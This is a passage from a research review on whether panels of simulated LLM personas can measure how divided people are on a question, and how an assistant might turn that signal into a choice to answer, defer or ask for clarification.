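The twins were less accurate on politics than on social questions and personality. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. On assisted dying, they might therefore represent committed believers and people with strong political views less well than moderates, even though both groups are important to the debate. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) adds that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and err especially often for Republicans and Black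 adults.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Jia and colleagues, whose personas matched the overall mix of answers best in areas that included politics and values, and showed no large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. But the studies used different measures, and a model can get the overall split on a political question right while giving many individuals the wrong view. Jia and colleagues also compared people by gender, age and household stage, not by party, race, income or education, where the other researchers found problems.

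*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) makes a stronger case for detailed personas. In it, Park and colleagues built simulated people from interviews with Americans, then used them to predict the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey and a personality test. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes, as Park and colleagues did themselves, that simulated people can predict answers to individual questions well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample.

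An assistant has no interviews with the people affected by a new question, so it usually has to invent stakeholders from a short description. Results for demographic personas are therefore a better guide to how these simulated stakeholders would perform than results for simulations based on long interviews.

### Why repeating a panel does not validate it

A developer can test a panel's reliability by running it several times and checking whether the results stay the same. Steady results don't show that the panel is valid, which would mean that its results are right.

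Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested both with a survey on plant-based meat alternatives, run in three weekly waves. They used three samples of real people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises the results, which cover 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

| Source of the answers | Average consistency between waves |
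|---|---|
| Synthetic people generated in one batch from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic people generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best procedure was almost as consistent as real people, but average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, but product perceptions and the relationships between answers were much less stable. The survey was about food products, so the exact figures may not apply to moral or political questions.

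A simulated panel that unanimously recommends gold in every run is perfectly reliable, in the sense of being consistent, whatever real people think. Rigid personas make this kind of reliability easier to achieve, because a model that always gives the most likely answer varies little. Only a comparison with real people's answers can show whether the panel's agreement reflects their views.

### Could a flawed panel still rank questions correctly?

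Defenders of panels can accept most of these findings and still argue that a panel only needs to rank questions correctly by how divisive they are, because developers can use human survey results to set the threshold.

The reply works against some distortions but not others.

| Distortion | Does the ranking survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model exaggerates every majority to the same degree | Yes, in a large enough panel | Scores fall, but their order stays the same |
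| The model reverses the majority | Yes | An 80–20 split and a 20–80 split have the same score |
| The wrong groups take each side | Yes, if the overall split is right | The score does not depend on who gave each answer |
| Every rating is one point too high | Yes, unless ratings reach the end of the scale | Variance does not depend on the average |
| The share saying yes is ten points too high on every question | No | A real 10% becomes 20% and looks more divided, while a real 90% becomes 100% and looks unanimous |
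| The model compresses opinion more on some topics | No | A contested question can fall below a less contested one |
| The model exaggerates group differences on some topics | No | A mildly divisive question can overtake a contested one |
| Everyone gives the same answer on many questions | No | All these questions tie at zero |

In the favourable case, a model exaggerates every majority equally. For example, it might cube the odds of the majority answer on every question, so that 2 to 1 becomes 8 to 1. Ranking the questions by disagreement would still give the same order, but a small panel would often fail to reveal it.

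| Real majority | Simulated majority | Chance that ten simulated people all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 7% |
| 67% | 89% | 31% |
| 75% | 96% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% |

With ten simulated people, a question that splits the public two to one would look unanimous almost a third of the time. Using a larger panel or asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of a vote would reduce the problem, but neither would help if the model gave the majority view with complete certainty.

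The harmless distortions do occur. According to the full title of *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), the models "largely preserve its socioeconomic structure". If compression worked like this on every subject, the defender would have a strong case. But *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models made the differences between societies too small and also got partly wrong which societies rate a behaviour higher or lower. The second error need not change the total disagreement in a panel, but it shows that compression is not the only distortion.

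Some direct evidence also suggests that models can rank things well. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that collects free-text answers and converts them into ratings by comparing their meaning with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy them with about 90% of the reliability that humans achieve when asked twice. However, the products all came from one field, and they were ranked by average popularity, which doesn't measure disagreement. Two products can have the same average when everyone mildly likes one and people either love or hate the other.

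The same source reports a weaker result for countries. In the European Social Survey, adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The improvement varied substantially between questions.

Uneven errors are the main problem for the defender's reply, and several of the studies found them. The models in Yu and colleagues' experiment wrote differing opinions on every religion question but on few political ones, so a panel might make religious questions look more divisive than equally contested political ones. Ratto found compression on some topics and exaggeration on others. In *Population Fidelity*, group differences in happiness always shrank, while those in religious attendance grew in almost half of the tests. Instruction tuning adds to the unevenness. On SimBench, it helped on questions where people agreed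 and hurt on those that divided them most.

These findings don't prove that the ranking fails, because differences between groups are only part of total disagreement. An assistant also only needs the ranking to put contested and uncontested questions on the right sides of the threshold. It can confuse the most divisive question with the tenth most divisive and still defer on both. The ranking is probably more trustworthy within one topic than across topics, where the distortions differ more.

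Panels may be most accurate on the questions where an assistant needs them least. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the polling company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could, after three largely discouraging studies. The synthetic sample reproduced the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and on results for particular groups. Verasight competes with synthetic polling, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits Özkan's suggestion that a model can get a well-known result right from memory.

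A correct ranking would also help the assistant only with deciding whether to defer. If the panel puts the wrong groups on each side, the score doesn't change, but an assistant that then explains who holds which view would mislead the user. For example, it might say that religious people oppose assisted dying and secular people support it, without mentioning how many people in each group think otherwise. The assistant can avoid this error by presenting the arguments without attributing them to demographic groups.

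Developers who fit a threshold to human answers may need to refit it when they change models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests of 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The original effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the claims and weakened for another 34%. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that persisted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. One of the three effects that grew stronger was models' tendency to favour some numbers when asked for random ones. Rigid simulated answers may have a similar cause, in which case more capable models will not necessarily vary their answers more.

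## Which panel designs make disagreement more informative?

A panel's designer decides how much to tell the model about each simulated person, whether those people talk to one another, how to use human data and which people to include. Each choice can raise or lower the disagreement score. A useful change raises the score on contested questions and leaves it low on the rest.

### How much detail does a persona need?

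Developers often write longer personas and add group discussion at the same time, so they can't tell which change made the answers more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested the two separately. Seven models from seven companies answered 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, such as what is wrong with capitalism and why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. The models answered with no persona and then as the same 20 people, described in increasing detail.

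Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer. Yao converted these opinions into embeddings and averaged the distance between every pair. An average of 0 means all the opinions are the same. The table shows this distance averaged over the seven models when each simulated person answered alone.

| Level | What the prompt said about the person | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.599 |
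| Role | Occupation, in one sentence | 0.659 |
| Basic | Also name, age, race, gender and location | 0.652 |
| Mid | Also education, income, marital status, religion and politics | 0.655 |
| Pro | Also a life story of about 150 words | 0.672 |

The occupation alone produced about four fifths of the gain in diversity that came with the full life story. On six of the seven models, adding the occupation increased diversity more than all the later steps combined, and on Llama it increased diversity about as much. Adding demographic details to the occupation reduced diversity on Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini. Yao suggests that the extra details may trigger stereotypes or push the model to keep the character consistent.

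Simpler methods had much smaller effects. On the models Yao tried them with, assigning an occupation added 0.064 to the average distance, and assigning a personality, such as analytical and cautious, added 0.025. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives added 0.007, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added 0.002.

Adding personas helped more than describing them at length. When Yao split the 20 most detailed personas into groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another, depending on the model. The figure was 29% when Yao randomly split answers DeepSeek gave without personas. A designer with a limited budget is probably better off with 20 one-line personas than with five biographies.

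These findings concern the diversity of the answers. Yao did not compare the answers with a survey of human opinion and notes that the diversity measure could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions. The measure counts differences in reasons as well as conclusions, so if a simulated teacher and a simulated farmer both support assisted dying for different reasons, the distance between their answers rises even though they agree.

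The choice of questions matters even more for an assistant. Yao selected questions that allow several reasonable positions, so the experiment doesn't show how an occupation affects answers to settled questions. If occupations spread those answers out just as much, the panel will produce more false alarms and be no better at distinguishing contested questions from settled ones.

Human readers did not clearly see the differences between persona levels either. Yao asked 27 people to compare matched pairs of answers and choose the one with the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the answer from the occupation prompt in 38% of judgements and the one with added demographics in 29%, a gap that could easily be chance. They chose the life-story answer less often than the occupation one (27% against 44%), although life stories had scored higher on the embedding measure. Some of the measured gain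 from longer personas may therefore reflect extra biographical detail rather than a broader range of viewpoints. However, these readers compared single answers, not whole panels.

### What happens when simulated people talk to one another?

Yao also compared single answers with interviews, in which each persona answered three times in a row, and with discussions among five personas. Going from no persona to a full life story increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% in interviews, 46% in single answers and 15% in discussions. Personas who could see each other's answers tended to come to frame the question the same way.

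Telling the personas to disagree did not fix this. In a further test with one model, that instruction raised the number of opinions per question from 72 to 120, but the opinions were no more spread out. The personas mostly rebutted points that had already been made.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared simulated groups with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy and healthcare. Real and simulated participants rated statements about the topic and ranked possible policies before and after deliberating. The study covers 1,980 sessions with five simulated participants each. In two thirds of the sessions the participants talked to each other, and in the rest they only repeated the survey. The table shows the average distance between participants' answers.

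| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Simulated, with a basic instruction to deliberate | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Simulated, with the norms of good deliberation spelled out | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Simulated people started much closer together than real people did, and they drifted slightly apart while real people moved a little closer. Their low starting figure comes partly from giving every participant the same instructions, but groups that mixed models from different companies still reached only about 9.5.

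Flechtner then tried personas in 60 sessions on three of the topics. For each topic, he sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their answers and turned each cluster into a description of someone's values. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human average, probably partly because each cluster got one seat regardless of its size. The models may also have exaggerated the descriptions. Adding personas can therefore take a panel from too little disagreement to too much, even when the personas are drawn from real answers.

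Discussion also brought the simulated people closer together on the considerations but not on the policies. In real assemblies, people moved closer on both, and more so on the policies.

Wali and Tayyab found that simulated people respond to new information differently from real people. They used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters read balanced briefings, discussed them and answered the same questions before and after. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the same briefings, hostility rose by 0.50 points among voters simulated by GPT-5.1, fell by 1.36 among those simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash and hardly changed among those simulated by DeepSeek V3.

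Even irrelevant articles about pasta, gardening and chess lowered the simulated voters' hostility by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in real voters after relevant briefings and discussion. When the simulated voters also saw one another's responses, GPT-5.1's voters moved in the wrong direction on 20% of these questions instead of 80%, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. These results give little reason to trust changes of opinion in simulated voters, though they measure average opinion and not its spread.

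### Should the panel vote before discussion, after it, or both?

*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) gives some evidence on whether a panel should vote before its members talk. In its 40 assemblies, one model played several characters, such as a Libertarian and a Communitarian, who debated and drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. Half of the assemblies included the Hegemon, a character meant to oppose the others.

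Some of the results support voting before discussion. The character who always spoke first supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a source, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. The character acting as secretary also misreported some votes, so a program should count them.

However, early votes do not guarantee real disagreement. In two of the six model families, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals were already as cooperative as everyone else's, so the persona had failed before anyone could put pressure on it, and a score taken before discussion would have missed the intended opposition too. The designer can check for this by asking each simulated person a question that their description already answers. If a persona described as a firm opponent of assisted dying votes to legalise it, the panel doesn't represent the views it was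 meant to include.

The evidence that discussion erases disagreement is also weaker than it first seems. Flechtner's simulated groups did not converge. Yao's discussions removed some of the kinds of opinion that personas had added, but did not bring opinions closer together on average. Ricaud and Galushko found that debate modestly changed which themes the constitutions emphasised and did not change how novel the clauses were.

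The better argument for measuring disagreement early is that a later score is hard to interpret. If real people still disagree after a good discussion, that might show the question is contested, because everyone has heard the other side's reasons. Simulated people can change their minds too much, too little or in the wrong direction, so their remaining disagreement doesn't support the same conclusion. An assistant should base its decision on the early votes and use any discussion only to collect arguments to show the user. None of these experiments tests whether the early or late score better ranks questions by how much they divide real people.

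### Training the model on survey results

A developer can also fine-tune the model on real response distributions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* with SubPOP, a dataset they built from American opinion surveys. Its training set has 3,229 questions and the answers of 22 groups, such as people living in the South.

For each pair of a question and a group, they put both in a prompt and read the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then adjusted the model to reduce the following loss:

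Loss = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the real group that chose answer i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. The loss is 0 when the two match. If a group splits 70 to 30, a model that predicts 75 to 25 has a loss of 0.006, and one that predicts 95 to 5 has a loss of 0.32. Training therefore strongly discourages the model from predicting near-unanimity when the real group is divided, an error that makes a panel miss contested questions.

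The researchers tested the tuned models on new topics from the same polling organisation, Pew, and on the General Social Survey. They measured error as Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the real distribution.

| Source of the prediction | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
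| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across four models, fine-tuning cut the error by 32% to 46% on the Pew questions and 39% to 42% on the other survey. The tuned models still did much worse than the human benchmark. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of them would need about 25 times more training data to reach an error of 0.07.

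Fine-tuning also made disagreement between groups more realistic. In the surveys, people's answers differed more the further apart their education levels were. Llama 2 7B did not reproduce this pattern when a prompt named the education level, but it did after fine-tuning on data from only two of the six levels. This is some of the better evidence that a design change can make a panel's disagreement more informative, and it is consistent with the success of small fine-tuned models at predicting annotators' disagreement.

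*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses and cut prediction error on new experiments by 26% to 30% compared with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues taught a model how answers shift from one group to another, which reduced the amount of real data needed by 53% to 69%.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on data from only 74 people in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims. They compared how well real and simulated people could tell true claims from false ones. The distance between the real and simulated distributions of this ability was 0.72 with a plain prompt and 0.17 after fine-tuning with an added layer that classifies answers. When the tuned model wrote its answers as text, the distance was 0.63, so the gain did not come from the training data alone. Accuracy also varied between demographic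 groups.

The gains from fine-tuning don't always carry over to a new survey. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested SubPOP-trained models on three new questions, and the models' estimates of the average answer were off by 86% on average. Much of that error came from a question about how many calories people had eaten, which is very different from an opinion question. But on the two opinion questions, the errors were 45% and 33%, about the same as the 48% and 31% from untuned models given only people's demographics.

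### Adding real answers to the prompt

Retrieval takes fewer resources than training. The assistant searches past surveys for similar questions, adds the real answers to the prompt and asks the model to predict the distribution of answers to the new question. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes a framework from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, that tests models in a similar way. Each model receives a group's demographics and earlier answers, then predicts how the group will split on a new policy question.

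The gains depend on how close the retrieved questions are to the one being asked. When Suh and colleagues gave four models the real distributions for the five most similar questions in their training set, all four did worse on the Pew topics than with the best plain prompt. Choi and colleagues had more success by showing the model how five real people answered the same questionnaire. This cut the distance from 0.72 to 0.23 when the model answered all 36 items at once, and from 0.48 to 0.41 when it answered them one at a time. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, a person's answers to related questions brought a small further improvement.

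Retrieval is therefore most promising when pollsters have already asked nearly the same question. On assisted dying, for example, the assistant could then use the poll results instead of simulating a panel.

### Correcting the panel's scores

Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects its results. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on validating simulations, calls this statistical calibration. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

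Corrected average = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

The second average covers a small group of real people who answered the question. Suppose 90% of simulated people support assisted dying. For 100 people who were polled, the model predicted 88% support, but the poll found 66%. The error is −22 points, and adding that to 90% gives a corrected figure of 68%.

Krsteski and colleagues used 100 real answers per question and a version of the formula that also adjusts the weight given to the model. Average errors fell from 35–86% to 3–5%. On a yes-or-no question, the corrected share also gives a corrected variance, but on a rating scale the spread would need its own correction because it can't be calculated from the average.

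This doesn't help much with a question that nobody has polled. An assistant with 100 real answers could also calculate the split directly. On average, adding the simulated answers helped only as much as having 1% to 7% more respondents would, depending on the method.

An assistant needs a correction that it can learn from old questions and apply to new ones. A developer could build one as follows.

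1. Collect several hundred questions that real people have answered, including some on which nearly everyone agrees.
2. Run the panel on all of them and record its disagreement scores.
3. Use half of the questions to fit a curve that converts a panel score into the human disagreement usually seen at that score.
4. Test the curve on the other half, with different topics in each half so that the test resembles new questions.
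5. Convert every new score with the curve before comparing it with the threshold.

If real people split 75 to 25 on average when the panel votes nine to one, the assistant should treat a nine-to-one vote as a sign of considerable disagreement. The developer can make this adjustment with a curve that maps panel disagreement to human disagreement, but a curve that always rises can't correct a panel that ranks questions in the wrong order of disagreement. Fitting a separate curve for each topic could correct the order, if the developer has enough data for each.

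Errors follow patterns that a developer can learn. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* trains a model on past surveys to predict how hard the simulated answers to a new question will be to correct, before anyone has answered it. The paper uses these predictions to decide where to spend money on real respondents, but an assistant could use them to decide when to ignore its panel. Zerhoudi's corrections also carried over from seven countries to five others, though on the same questions. Neither result shows how many misses or false alarms a curve would prevent.

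### Who should sit on the panel?

Human data can't settle who belongs on the panel, because different members answer different questions.

| Members | What their disagreement estimates | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should assisted dying be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A population sample | How divided the public is | Many people are wrong or unsure | About two to one in favour in Britain |
| Experts | How unsettled the evidence is | Almost none disagree | They can inform the factual parts only |
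| Affected people | Whether their interests or values conflict | Their worries don't change the evidence | Patients, relatives and doctors may want different things |

Organisers of human meetings make similar distinctions. *Finding Common Ground* (Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decision conferences, where participants represent the main perspectives on an issue and try to agree on what to do, from expert elicitation, which combines specialists' opinions into a numerical estimate. eWEEK adds that a public decision often gains legitimacy when the people it affects most are heard, even if they are not representative of the population.

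Mixing groups with opposing views can increase disagreement within a panel. Suppose 90% of the public supports a policy and 90% of the small group it would harm opposes it. A panel drawn from either group alone has a variance of 0.09. If each group gets half the seats, support is 50% and the variance is 0.25, the maximum. The higher variance reflects a real conflict between the groups, but it greatly overstates disagreement among the public. Reporting each group's votes separately avoids this confusion.

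A single panel member can also distort the signal. If five members of a six-person panel agree on everything and the sixth always objects, the variance is 0.14 on every question, more than half the maximum. In Ricaud and Galushko's experiment, the Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions with one model and none with another, so the same member could cause constant false alarms or have no effect, depending on the model.

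The mix of personas in a panel also affects the disagreement score. Yao's 20 personas included six Democrats, six Republicans and five liberals or progressives, but only one moderate. Yao wanted varied opinions and did not claim that the group was representative. An assistant that used this panel to measure public disagreement would probably overestimate polarisation on political questions.

Leaving people out of a panel can remove disagreement. A panel of doctors might agree about a treatment because none of them has to live with its side effects.

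The designer could use experts for questions of fact and affected people for conflicts of interest, but the assistant would then have to know which kind of question it faces before running the panel, and the panel is partly meant to help it find that out. The assistant could instead run separate panels of experts, affected people and the general public, and compare the results. If the experts agreed and the public was divided, that would suggest a factual question that many people get wrong, as with vaccines. This comparison depends on how well the experts are simulated, and they may agree only because they all come from the same model.

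## How well can an assistant turn the signal into a decision?

Even a well-chosen panel produces only a score, and the assistant must still decide whether that score justifies deferring and, if so, what to do instead of answering. Most research on this step uses ambiguous or difficult factual questions and varies one model's answers rather than simulating stakeholders. This research therefore mainly tests the third claim, that an assistant can choose the right form of deferring.

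### When is deferring worth the cost?

Suppose a one-sided answer to a contested question costs L, and needlessly deferring on an uncontested question costs c. If p is the probability that the question is contested, answering has an expected cost of pL and deferring has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Deferring is cheaper when

p > c / (c + L)

If L is four times c, the assistant should defer whenever the probability is above 20%.

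If 10 of 100 questions are contested, and a panel flags 70% of the contested ones and 30% of the rest, it raises 7 correct flags and 27 false ones. About 21% of the flagged questions (7 of 34) are therefore contested. That is just above the threshold, so the assistant should act on the flag, but acting on it gains almost nothing. The table shows the total loss over the 100 questions, counting each needless deferral as 1.

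| Cost of a one-sided answer | Threshold | Always answer | Always defer | Follow the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 30 | 90 | 36 |
| 4 | 20% | 40 | 90 | 39 |
| 10 | 9% | 100 | 90 | 57 |
| 30 | 3% | 300 | 90 | 117 |

This panel helps only if a one-sided answer is between about 4 and 21 times as bad as a needless deferral. Below that range, the assistant would do better to answer every question, and above it, to defer on every question. The panel would be more useful if contested questions were more common. If 30 in every 100 questions were contested, half of its flags would be correct.

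The harm from each kind of error also differs between questions. On vaccines, a needless deferral could do more harm than a one-sided answer to a contested question. If we score the harm at 10 for the deferral and 4 for the one-sided answer, the threshold rises to 71%. The assistant therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for every topic, but setting one for each question requires it to estimate the harm from each error as well as the disagreement.

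The rule also assumes that deferring has no downside when a question really is contested. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of answers on contentious American political issues, found that moving from a one-sided answer to a balanced one reduced approval by less than 10%. If deferring correctly carries a loss of d, the threshold becomes c / (c + L − d). With L at 4 and c at 1, a d of 0.2 raises the threshold from 20% to 20.8%. The example panel's flags are right 20.6% of the time, so the assistant should ignore them at the higher threshold.

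Developers already use informal versions of this rule. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an instruction from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Under this instruction, the assistant weighs the drawbacks of a wrong assumption against those of asking, and usually attempts an answer unless a mistake would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. People may reason similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask a clarifying question when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do with full information.

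### Would the user's reply change the answer?

A question is useful only if the reply could lead to a better answer, and a disagreement score doesn't measure that. Suppose gold and silver are equally likely to suit the recipient, and a suitable recommendation is worth 10 points and an unsuitable one 0. A guess is then worth 5 points on average. If asking reveals the right metal, and we subtract 1 point for the user's effort, asking is worth 9 points, so the assistant should ask.

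Now suppose the panel is evenly split between two shops that sell the same necklace at the same price. The entropy is again 1 bit, but no reply from the user could improve the recommendation, so the assistant should choose a shop without asking.

Asking first isn't always best, even when the reply matters. If the user can correct a wrong recommendation and doing so loses 1 point, guessing first is worth 9.5 points on average, because the user needs to correct it only half the time.

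In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this calculation. It lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how the user would reply to a possible question under each interpretation, and estimates how much that reply would improve its final answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the user's effort of reading and answering the question.

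On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that ask to reduce uncertainty, including an entropy threshold, were about as accurate as the assistant but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The researchers also tested the assistant on simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a finished answer, the assistant relied on their corrections and interrupted them less. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, tended to ask for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

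Language models played the users in both experiments, so real people may answer less helpfully. The simulated people are possible versions of a single user. For an underspecified request, they are probably more useful than a panel of stakeholders. When someone is choosing jewellery as a gift, for example, what the recipient wears matters more than a jeweller's opinion.

The same calculation would rarely favour asking a clarifying question about assisted dying, so the assistant would need to estimate separately how much a fair account of the main positions would help.

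### Can varied answers show when to ask?

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model can identify the requests that clarification would help with. One example is "Who won the US Open?", which could refer to several events. But an ambiguous request doesn't always need a clarifying question. Someone who says "She's from Boston" almost certainly doesn't mean Boston, Georgia.

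In one method, the model writes a clarifying question and then generates ten replies that a user might give. A program then calculates the replies' semantic entropy, a measure of how much they differ in meaning. The assistant asks the question if the replies differ and answers without asking if they all point to one interpretation.

The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One asks the model whether a follow-up question is needed, and the other generates several answers to the original request and measures their entropy. The tests covered factual questions, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a request that would benefit from clarification higher than one that wouldn't.

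| Task and model | Ask whether to clarify | Vary the answers | Simulate the user's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, GPT-3 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 13B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

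Most of these scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best result came from GPT-3 on factual questions. There, simulating replies and then asking about the 30% of requests with the highest scores captured 49% of the benefit of asking about all of them, compared with 30% for a random choice. Varying the answers did equally well, so simulating the user added nothing in this case.

The experiment also gave the assistant ideal clarifying questions, which another model wrote with access to all the interpretations. An assistant that had to write its own questions would probably gain less.

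In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to detect ambiguous questions. They had a model repeatedly list all the plausible answers to a question, and the classifier used how often each answer appeared. On a set of questions about short stories, Llama 2 70B was right 47% of the time when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. A simple rule based on its answers was right 62% of the time, and the classifier was right 71% of the time.

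These results are mixed on the fourth claim, that a panel does better than a direct question. Asking the model directly how people would split has worked better on opinion surveys than simulating those people, but asking it directly whether a question is ambiguous has worked worse than examining several answers. This may be because the model can draw on reported opinion about a topic such as assisted dying, but may not detect a second meaning until it has produced an answer that depends on it. However, the ambiguity tests used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may detect ambiguity better when asked.

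### Can an assistant tell why the answers differ?

If a model's answers differ because the question is ambiguous, the assistant should ask the user. If they differ because the model lacks knowledge, the assistant should look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell the two causes apart by having a second model read the answers.

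The researchers collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. For "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who then took over. Both are right for part of the year, so a second model attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in the question. On a physics question about a torch, half the answers described the battery as storing electrical energy instead of chemical energy, and the second model attributed the disagreement to a gap in knowledge.

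To test the labels, the researchers clarified each question, collected ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. The table shows the results for a set of factual questions, many of them ambiguous.

| Label from the second model | Fall in entropy, Llama 3 8B | Fall in entropy, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 42% |
| Both causes | 28% | 32% |
| Missing knowledge | 24% | 30% |

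The order is as expected, but the differences are modest. Clarification helped considerably even when the second model had labelled the cause as missing knowledge, so the labels separate the two causes only roughly. The researchers had no correct labels to compare them with.

Identifying the missing knowledge was more useful. On difficult physics questions where GPT-4o's answers varied, accuracy rose from 30% to 72% when the second model identified the missing concept and the researchers added a short explanation of it from the web. A panel could help in a similar way if the assistant read the simulated people's reasons and looked up any fact they disputed.

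*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* tests Belief-Augmented Generation, which shows a model ten of its own answers and tells that same model to use them to decide whether to ask a question, abstain or answer, so the method needs no second model. The researchers tested six models on 1,832 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. In the tests, another model played a user with one particular meaning in mind.

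Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the best prompt for each model and a second set of ten answers sampled before the final reply. Telling the models to ask or abstain when appropriate, without the sampled answers, raised it by only about 4 points. Accuracy here excludes questions on which the model abstained, so part of the gain came from skipping questions it would have got wrong. For the two Qwen models, abstaining was the main source of improvement.

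Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, gained the least from seeing its sampled answers. Its accuracy was 59.1% by default, 67.4% with the instructions alone and at most 69.8% with the sampled answers. More capable models may get most of the benefit from being told they are allowed to ask, although one model is weak evidence for this.

The models were good at picking out questions they would get wrong. After seeing its ten answers to a question, Qwen3 14B chose whether to answer directly, ask or abstain. Its default accuracy was 69% on the questions it chose to answer, 17% on those where it chose to ask and 12% on those where it chose to abstain. The models were much worse at telling whether a question was ambiguous or they just didn't know the answer. Among the questions that Gemini chose to clarify, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. For Qwen3 8B, the figures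 were 57% and 55%.

A model sometimes attributed its own mistakes to an ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, when its answers named different actors for the same role, it might attribute the difference to several adaptations of the film when there was only one. An assistant could likewise attribute a panel split to a conflict of values when the split came from a misremembered fact.

### Does an assistant reveal a conflict that it has detected?

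Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing personas at once, without saying which had priority. The eight pairs included risk-seeking and risk-averse, conservative and progressive, and buyer and seller. The models then answered ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income at the races. In a separate question, the researchers asked the models whether the two personas were compatible.

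| What the model's reply contained | Asked about compatibility | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that both personas' demands could not be fully met | 33% | 7% |
| A tension or trade-off, without that statement | 63% | 43% |
| No mention of a conflict | 4% | 50% |

The models acknowledged some conflict in 96% of replies when asked, but in only half of ordinary replies. They stated the incompatibility outright in 33% of replies when asked and in 7% of ordinary replies. A model can therefore detect a conflict without disclosing it.

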